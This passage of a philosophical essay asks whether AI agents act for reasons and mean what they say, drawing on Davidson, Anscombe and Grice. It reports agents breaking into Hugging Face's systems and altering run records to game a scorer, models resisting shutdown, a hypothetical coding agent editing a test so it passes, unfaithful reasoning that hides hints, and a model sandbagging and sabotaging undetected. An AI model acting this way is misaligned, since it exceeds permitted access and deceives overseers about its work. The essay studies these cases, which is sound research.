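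Their belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had. Someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would find their effort pointless. It makes sense only given what the agents believed, which is why Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about the world.

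The investigators also had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
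| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the labelling system assigned understanding the scorer to around 60 per cent and finding solutions or records to roughly 30 per cent. These figures are less reliable than they look because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully and the two leading motives are hard to separate. An agent might want the records of other attempts in order to learn how the scorer had treated them. METR's ranking is plausible, but 89 agents out of 100 is far too many to say that nobody was looking for solutions.

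The evidence conflicts on whether the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. A Fortune report (2026), published after Hugging Face's own findings, suggested that the models may not have considered the work "cheating" and were just completing a task. But in the sample METR checked, agents often wrote that the activity was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was part of it. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another admitted the same and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

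If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the agents intended to get into Hugging Face's systems as a means of learning about the scorer. They knew that they had no permission, but the lack of permission did not help them reach their goal. They also intended to deceive the scorer, and some planned to do so by altering the records of their own runs. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people.

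OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent may therefore be true, just as Bob bore no malice towards Alice's car, but a lack of malice doesn't make the break-in an accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which could be true even if the agents knew exactly what they were doing.

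### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction

In experiments Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models kept working on a task despite a notice that their computer was about to shut down. We could describe the models as trying to preserve themselves or as trying to finish the task.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for the second description in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions both to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, but it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. If the models had been resisting in order to survive, this change of wording should have had much less effect.

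Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) replies that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown even when explicitly told not to. How often this happened depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, but also on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

The reply shows that ambiguity can't explain every case, but the remaining cases need not be self-preservation. A model may also disobey a clear instruction because training has given it a strong tendency to finish tasks. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. It intends to stay on only as a means of doing so, and would have no reason to resist if somebody else were certain to bring the coffee. We could test a model in the same way, by guaranteeing that another system will finish the job and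 seeing whether the model still resists. If it does, we would have some reason to think that it wants to keep running for its own sake, though it might also be playing the part of a threatened machine from stories in its training data.

### Lessons from a chimp

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading intentions into striking episodes of this kind. Their *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

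Summerfield and colleagues think that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warn that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. The shutdown dispute supports their warning. The descriptions "it refused to die" and "it tried to finish the task" both fit the original episodes, and only a change in the instructions showed that the difference mattered.

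Safety researchers can fairly reply that one well-documented break-in is enough to show that an agent *can* break into a company's systems, and that the company suffers the damage whatever the agent intended. The warning about single cases applies to claims about why the agent did it. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that nobody could run on Washoe, such as restarting it from the same point with one sentence changed.

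METR's investigation shows why being able to do this matters. METR had over a thousand records to compare, but OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR could not run it again with the scorer's workings explained in advance. That would have tested more directly whether the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer.

The coding agent's single edit is also an anecdote, but the programmer can rerun the agent. She could start it many times from the moment before the edit, guarantee that the test suite will pass in some runs, and leave the others unchanged. She should write down beforehand which result would count against the claim that the agent meant to hide the fault. If the agent usually reports the fault when the suite is certain to pass, that claim is probably false.

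## Acting for a reason and knowing why

Suppose the programmer's reruns show that the agent wanted the suite to pass. It may also have worked out that whoever wrote the test had made a mistake, and that 107.10 was wrong. Both reasons favoured the same edit, but only the second would reassure the programmer, so she would want to know which one the agent acted on.

### Having a reason and acting on it

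Similarly, Larry could have gone to his barber for a haircut or for a cream soda. According to Davidson, the reason Larry acted on is the one that caused him to go.

Davidson argued against followers of Wittgenstein, such as A. I. Melden, who held that a reason can't be a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melden assumed that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. But a driver doesn't count as intentionally signalling a turn unless she means to signal, so her intention and her act are logically connected. Davidson replied that this connection holds only between descriptions of the intention and the act. Similarly, we call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, but the exposure is still a separate event that causes the burn.

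Philosophers who still deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason a person acted on from the reasons she merely had. One suggestion uses counterfactuals. Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then she eats it for her health. On this view, the counterfactuals are true because of the goal her action serves, not because of any cause inside her.

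Both sides can use the tax table from earlier to test why the coding agent made the edit. If the agent doesn't make the edit when shown proof that 107.10 is right, it was probably correcting what it took to be a mistake. If it still makes the edit, wanting the suite to pass was enough to lead it to do so.

This check is less informative when either reason would have been enough alone. An agent that believed the test was wrong, but would have changed it anyway, makes the same edit with or without the tax table. Davidson would say there is still a fact about which reason produced the edit on this occasion. Nobody could look inside Larry to find out, but researchers could try suppressing one of the two candidate states in a model's activations to see whether the edit still occurs.

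### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe instead identified intentional action as action to which her question "Why?" applies, and which the agent knows she is doing without observing it. I have to look to find out what somebody else is writing on a board, but not to know what I am writing myself. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and said that we also know the position of our own limbs without observation.

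Practical knowledge also differs from observation in what counts as a mistake. If I think a colleague is writing "Tuesday" when she is writing "Thursday", my belief is wrong. But if I mean to write "Tuesday" and write "Thursday" instead, the mistake is in what I wrote.

Davidson doubted that people always know what they are intentionally doing. He imagined a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies, with no confidence that the tenth is legible. If all ten are coming out, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and try again, he does know that he is making ten, just as someone can know that she is crossing a street before she reaches the other side. If he has only one attempt, they say, success would be too lucky to count as intentional.

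John Schwenkler gives a case that is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which. The one he is filling happens to be intact. He is filling it intentionally, but he can say only that he thinks he is. Davidson himself accepted a weaker requirement, that a person must know what he is doing under at least one description. The man meets this requirement because he knows that he is pumping, and the coding agent would need to know only that it was changing a number.

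Philosophers also disagree about how people know what they are doing. Sarah Paul thinks that we know our intentions and infer from them, quickly and unconsciously, what we are doing. Peter Carruthers thinks that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people, but with more evidence. A generative agent's scaffold gives the model a record of its earlier steps before each new one, so Carruthers's account might seem to fit such an agent well. An agent that knew its actions only from this record would know them in the same way as an auditor who read it.

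### Reasons in writing

Written reasoning seems to satisfy both Davidson and Anscombe. Suppose the coding agent wrote, before the edit, "The expected total looks wrong, so I'll correct the test." This sentence gives a reason, and it could be a cause of the edit, because the model computes its request to change the file from text that includes it. It also answers Anscombe's question "Why?" before the agent has done anything it could observe.

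But the model might have requested the edit even if it had written something else. It learned from text in which people usually give respectable reasons for changing things, and it may have given one only because of that. As we saw, a model in a maze usually favours its final move long before stating it. Even if the sentence did influence the edit, a habit of making tests pass might have produced the sentence. We therefore need to check whether the written reasoning affects what the model does and whether it mentions what else affected it. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it accurately reflects what produced the answer.

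*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early study of whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. So written reasoning is sometimes a cause of the answer, but models don't always need it.

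### Hints that go unmentioned

To study the second point, researchers add something to a prompt that could influence the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning supported the new answers without mentioning the cues.

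Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

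Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

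| What the hint said | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

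(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.)

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. But the lowest figure, for the hint about an earlier conversation, may be partly an artefact. That hint changed only about 11 per cent of answers, or 650, and a model can change its answer for no clear reason when its prompt changes. Some of the 650 changes may have had nothing to do with the hint, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

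The rates also depend on how researchers word the hints and judge the replies. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Judging the same replies by a different procedure raised the average over all 12 models from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. So we shouldn't treat any of these figures as a fixed measure of a model's honesty.

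*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is a good one because not every cause of a decision is a reason for it. If a colleague's remark makes me check a calculation and I find a mistake, the mistake is my reason for correcting the calculation, and I needn't mention the colleague. But the hints in Young's study pointed to wrong answers. If a model finds a plausible argument for a wrong answer just after a professor has endorsed that answer, it has probably given the professor some weight, even if the argument also influenced it.

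Models can also rationalise without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for signs of this using ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. It might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked separately whether it is shorter, with plausible geographical reasons each time. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

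The most worrying result for the coding agent comes from Anthropic's study, in which models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. The coding agent may similarly have learned to change tests because this earned reward, without being taught to write the reason down.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Or they may just have learned to keep their answers short. Either way, a programmer who reads only the final report will usually miss the hint's influence.

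### When a model controls what it writes

An agent's reasoning can leave out some influences and still show a reader that the agent is about to do something harmful. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack.

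Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This might be only because it has less to include, since OpenAI also found that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in a code within ordinary text. These tests don't show how often Astra would evade monitoring unprompted.

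Forkast reports that Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9 per cent to Sol's 16.1 per cent. This matters for the philosophy of action as well as for safety, because if a model can choose what to write while it works on something else, then writing the reasoning is another thing it does, and we can ask why it wrote what it did. A chess player who thinks aloud in front of her opponent may be describing her real plans, but her opponent would be unwise to rely on what she says.

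Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique so far that people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Philosophers have never supposed that people must put their reasons into words before acting, so such a model could still act for reasons. We would have to find those reasons by changing its circumstances or its activations.

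### The shoppers and the stockings

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour without lying, which psychologists call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that its position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using a theory about what usually makes someone choose, and that an observer could apply the same theory just as well.

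The models in Turpin's experiment are clearly similar to the shoppers. A model has read a vast number of human explanations and could easily supply one that fits. It would be unfair to say that an agent never acts for reasons because it sometimes misreports them, unless we would say the same of shoppers, who also misreport theirs.

The comparison is imperfect, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer, and that reasoning may influence the answer. The shoppers also seem not to have known that position mattered. Many of Young's models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answers, which is more like a shopper who says to herself that she always takes the item on the right, then tells the assistant she chose it for the fabric.

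More importantly for Anscombe, the shoppers knew what they were doing, even if they didn't know what had made them do it. A shopper who pointed to the pair on the right didn't need to watch her hand to know she was choosing it. Evidence about hints doesn't show whether a model has even this much practical knowledge.

### Did you mean to say that?

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The model typically said it was an accident.

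It could have worked this out as an outsider would, by noticing that "bread" was an odd reply. To test this, Lindsey went back and added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations for the original sentence, before the word appeared. The text was exactly the same as before. Now the model tended to accept the word as intended, and invented an explanation of why it had come to mind. (In one case, it found its own explanation so strange that it took it back.)

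Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and ruled out some simpler explanations. Adding a representation of some other word didn't have the same effect, so interference alone doesn't explain the result. Nor did adding "bread" during the later question, so the model wasn't agreeing just because that representation was active when it answered. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed it more weakly.

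This is possible because a model's activations at each point in a text don't depend on anything that comes later, so the activations from just before the reply still contain information about what the model was about to output. The model can use this information when it processes the question. Lindsey thinks it probably checks whether the word in the reply matches those earlier activations.

The result fits Anscombe's account surprisingly well in one respect. When the word doesn't match, the model treats the word as the mistake, as I would if I meant to write "Tuesday" and saw "Thursday" on the board. The model's answer also depends on something not visible in the text. But the model checks a word it has already received, whereas Anscombe's writer knows what she is writing as she writes it. Paul's account seems closer, since the model appears to compare what it did with what it had been going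 to do.

We might also doubt that the earlier activations contain an intention. They may contain only a prediction of the next word, and a smoker can expect to smoke by midnight without intending to. Lindsey would reply that the software picks the assistant's words from the model's predictions, so for those words a prediction partly functions as an intention. To separate the two, we could have the model predict what the *user* will say, replace the user's word with another, and ask the model whether it meant to say that. A model that knows its own actions should answer that the word was the user's. If it instead apologises for saying the word by accident, it is only reporting that the word didn't match its prediction.

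Even when the model's answer about whether it meant the word depended on its own earlier state, its invented explanation of why did not describe what had happened, which was that a researcher had added something to its activations. As with the shoppers, knowing what one did does not guarantee knowing why.

Later studies support parts of this picture. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to decide whether this had happened. They concluded that models trained further after pretraining recognise their own text. However, they had also suggested that the model look for unfamiliar phrasing and sudden changes of style. An attentive reader could do this with anyone's writing, so a correct verdict alone isn't evidence of practical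 knowledge.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated a different experiment of Lindsey's on two large open models. The researchers added a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The models could often tell that something was unusual but were unreliable at identifying the concept, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

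This weakens claims that models can read their own thoughts, but it is less of a problem for the "bread" experiment. If the model had only been detecting that something was odd, adding any word would have worked as well as adding the right one. Still, Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable, that he used few prompts, and that such interference never occurs in normal use.

Knowing that one meant a single word also doesn't amount to knowing that one is repairing a program. We could try a similar experiment on the coding agent by adding an edit it never requested to its record, then asking whether it meant to make that edit. If it disowned the added edit but accepted its real ones, even when both looked equally sensible, it would seem to know its actions from more than reading the record. An agent whose scaffold had replaced the earlier steps with a short summary would probably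 be much worse at telling the edits apart, because the activations from those steps would no longer be available.

### Dispositions or deliberation

People who act for reasons sometimes have to choose between conflicting reasons. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training methods don't give language models the ability to do this. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Millière thinks this produces only shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways to prompts like those used in training. When two norms conflict in an unfamiliar case, the model's reply depends on which disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly. Someone can therefore get a model to break its rules by making a refusal seem unhelpful.

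Con artists exploit people in the same way. One might phone an employee, pretend to be a colleague who can't open some files just before a deadline, and ask for access. The employee wants to help but also has to protect the files. If she is tired or rushed, she may give in. But she can stop to ask what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether she could help more safely. Millière thinks the ability to deliberate like this makes people harder to manipulate than models.

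He says deliberation of this kind requires an agent, at a minimum, to notice when norms conflict, judge how much each matters in the circumstances, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on its conclusion.

Writing out considerations before answering, as reasoning models do, may not be enough to meet these requirements. When Millière tried several known manipulations on DeepSeek-R1, the model sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. At other times, it refused in its final answer but had already written the dangerous material in its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 did better than the older GPT-4o on one benchmark, but 28 per cent of attacks using the most effective techniques still succeeded against it.

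The cases in which R1 raised a concern and then complied illustrate Davidson's problem. The model had a reason to refuse and stated it, but didn't act on it. This fails Millière's fourth requirement, but it doesn't show that the model never deliberated, because a person can also conclude that she shouldn't do something and then do it. Millière's examples are individual conversations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

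Millière sees promise in a method called deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains models to reason about its safety rules before they reply. In o1, this reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The models he tested are now old, and OpenAI says that Astra is much harder to manipulate than Sol. This doesn't refute Millière, because more thorough training could have improved Astra's habits without improving its ability to weigh one norm against another. He notes that security training shapes people's quick reactions as well as their careful ones, so some human resilience to manipulation may be habit too.

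To tell habit from deliberation in the coding agent, we could change what is at stake. We could put the same failing test into a program that bills real customers and into a practice exercise that will be deleted tomorrow, and tell the agent in both cases that the programmer is in a hurry. An agent that weighs speed against accuracy should search longer for the fault in the billing program. Suppose it does, and writes that it is doing so because customers will rely on the total. We could then replace that sentence with "nobody will use this program" and change the project's description to match. If the agent still searches just as long, it probably wasn't doing so for the customers' sake.

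## Meaning something by what is said

An agent that explains why it searched so long for a fault seems to be telling the programmer something. Generative agents do much of their work with words. They report results, ask for permission and promise to check before they delete a file. Whether they really tell, ask or promise anything depends on what these acts require besides the right words.

### Saying, telling and causing

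The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things a person does when she speaks. Suppose a programmer says to a colleague, "There's a fault in the invoice code."

- She utters a sentence with a certain meaning, which Austin called a locutionary act.
- In uttering it, she warns her colleague. Warning is an illocutionary act, and so are telling, asking, promising and ordering.
- By warning him, she gets him to postpone a release. Having an effect on someone through speech is a perlocutionary act.

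The coding agent's message that all tests pass led the programmer to think the job was finished. But a fuel gauge stuck at "full" also gives a driver a false belief, and we wouldn't say the gauge told him a falsehood. The message's effect on the programmer therefore doesn't show whether the agent's sentence meant anything, or whether the agent told the programmer anything by writing it.

According to Paul Grice, a speaker means something when she intends to affect her hearer partly by getting him to recognise that intention. Philosophers call this a communicative intention. A programmer who leaves a failing test on her screen may want her colleague to notice it, but he will learn of the fault whether or not he realises that she wanted him to. If she tells him about it, he believes her partly because he sees that she is trying to inform him.

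By this standard, an agent's requests to its tools aren't communication. The scaffold matches the request to a fixed format and runs the command without having to recognise anyone's intention.

### An argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences don't even have a literal meaning:

1. What someone utters has a literal meaning only if certain intentions and beliefs about words lie behind it.
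2. Language models can't have those intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Sita thinks she sees an animal, but it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can tell. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Even so, Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners could hardly have guessed that intention.

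They extend the argument to words in general. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning vary. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean a car's luggage space in Britain, so when Sita says there is something in the boot, we have to know what she intends to tell which conventions she is following.

The intention needn't be a conscious thought. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animals and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that connection between thought and speech is her implicit intention.

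Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that a bat can. In their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word "bat" refers to in the answer. The reader assumes it is the animal because only then would the answer be relevant and useful. They call this "ersatz meaning", because the reader pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

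### How a model handles "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case that models lack even implicit intentions with tokens, the units into which text is split for a model. A common method builds tokens by merging characters that often occur together, so a set made from English will probably include "ee" but not "aa". Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that this destroys the information about which units have meaning. However, software can normally rebuild the text exactly from its tokens, so the model receives all the information in the text. People also have to work out where the words are in what they hear. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it".

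Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat a text is about, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with. Each layer then changes the vector to suit the surrounding text, as with "bank". Stone and Stojnić describe how a model learns to separate the senses of a word. It makes better predictions if it gives "serve" a higher probability near the tennis kind of racket and "din" a higher probability near the noisy kind, so training gradually makes its vectors for the two senses more different. They cite studies of BERT, an early language model from Google, as evidence that models encode fine-grained senses of words.

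This comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves require. If Sita means the animal because a representation of the animal leads her to say "bat", we can ask whether a model's word has a similar cause. Researchers could edit the activations behind the answer about flying mammals, replacing the animal sense with the sporting one. If the model then wrote about cricket instead of wings, a representation specific to one sense would have guided its words.

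They also argue that if a model has any implicit intentions, it intends only to predict tokens, since training rewards nothing else. But as we saw with Lazar's argument, what training rewarded doesn't show what the trained model does. The claim also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which can score a whole reply or a finished task.

This later training doesn't show that models have communicative intentions either. Stone and Stojnić doubt that they do, and observe that rewarding pleasing replies needn't favour any particular message. A model might learn to start with "Yes" because people like to hear it, and tell a user who suggested P, "Yes, it's Q." Similarly, training a coding agent on whether tests pass doesn't reward it for what the programmer comes to believe.

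Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast a speaker's choice of words with a model's random choice of tokens. Sita can choose among several wordings, but all of them express her thought, whereas the tokens a model picks from needn't have any meaning in common. This is a fair description of single tokens, but may not be true of whole messages. We could run the coding agent's final step fifty times. If it sometimes wrote "All tests pass" and sometimes "No failures", but never "Two tests fail", the randomness would affect only its wording.

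Their better argument is a thought experiment about a language they call English*. It has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its speakers happen to produce exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English texts, and would write the same sentences. The model's inner workings therefore can't by themselves determine what its words are about, even if they distinguish one "bat" from the other.

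### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that a model's inner workings don't settle what its words are about, but say the same is true of people. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words would still have referred to different liquids, because each group had learned to use the word around the liquid on its own planet.

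Names work in a similar way. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he repeats it in a message to a friend. Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel better. Luke has still said something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

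A model that learned the name from the same sentence might be in Luke's position. People wrote its training text using words that already referred to things, so the text is more than a set of bare shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that we should ask whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, not whether it has ever met Peano. They don't claim to have shown that a model does belong.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think that Luke also needs an intention to use the name as others do. They quote Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require a very modest intention of this kind, which a small child could have, and leave open whether models have it. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. We could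 investigate whether a model has this intention by telling it about an aardvark called Peano and checking whether it keeps the animal's properties apart from the mathematician's, both in its activations and in what it writes.

Mandelkern and Linzen use a thought experiment to show that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. Most people would agree that Izzy can write about Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that a speaker without intentions could refer to anything. A coding agent is also less isolated than Izzy, because it can open, run and change the file it calls "the invoice test".

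### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald first defend "bibliotechnism", the view that models are a means of passing on human writing, like libraries and photocopiers. On this view, models can write meaningful text without having any attitudes or belonging to any community. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, but it has meaning because the words come from human writers and the program preserves the sentence's structure. A program that picked words at random would produce a sentence only by luck, as the wind might in sand. They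 think language models are more like the first program, because a model produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves the meaning of the original, and that a model responds to statistical patterns instead. But some of what an agent writes is close to a copy. The test program might print "40 passed", which has meaning because of what the program's writers intended. When the agent reports "All tests pass", it paraphrases that line. If we changed the line to "39 passed, 1 failed" and the agent's report changed to match, that would be some evidence that the agent preserves the meaning of what it reads.

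Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him. In a second task, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

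The new names might get their meaning from human intentions at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald examine four possibilities:

- People's feedback during training might supply it, but models without such feedback also seem able to do the task.
- The developers may have intended the model's words to be meaningful. But then the same model would produce meaningless text if another team had built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
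- The user may have intended the new name to refer to someone. But the name would seem just as meaningful if a program had produced the prompt by chance.
- Readers may give the name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think this the most promising reply, but it threatens to give meaning to far too much, such as the croak of a frog that sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain.

An interpretationist can say instead that the model has beliefs and intentions, and that it meant Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald don't insist on this solution, but they show what defenders of the library view have to explain without attributing beliefs and intentions to the model.

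Coding agents invent names all the time, but these names are weaker evidence of an intention than "Marion Starlight" is. If an agent writes a function called `tidy_total`, the rules of the programming language make the name refer to that function, whatever the agent intended. When the agent later tells the programmer that the rounding happens in `tidy_total`, the name already has a use that both of them can follow.

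### Meaning without a speaker who means it

Stone and Stojnić think that philosophers have set too strict a standard for meaningful language, even when people are the ones using it. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. She has said something false and loses the point, because "rats" has its usual meaning even though she didn't intend to use the word. In another example, a doctor writes a text for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient. The nurse can fairly say that she followed the message.

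They explain such cases by how people produce speech. A thought activates several related words in memory, and the speaker says the most active one, even when it is the wrong one. Which word someone has used depends on this selection and on the word's history, and the conventions of the language then determine what it means. Since models also learn words from human use and select among them, the same account applies to their outputs. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

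The example of Sita and the bat can't be used to choose between this view and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. Sita intended the animal word, and presumably her mind also selected it, so both views imply that she said something false. The slip of the tongue is a better test because the speaker intends one word but says another, and the meaning seems to depend on the word she says.

Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" refers to Phil if Liz was responding to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence merely compares what Phil and Liz did. They argue that linguistic rules determine who "him" is once we know how the two halves are connected. But something must still determine which connection the speaker made, and her intention is an obvious candidate. The coding agent might write, "The test compared the total with an old figure,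 so I changed it." The rules of English may leave open whether "it" refers to the test, the total or the figure. The agent's record would show what it changed, but not necessarily what the sentence meant.

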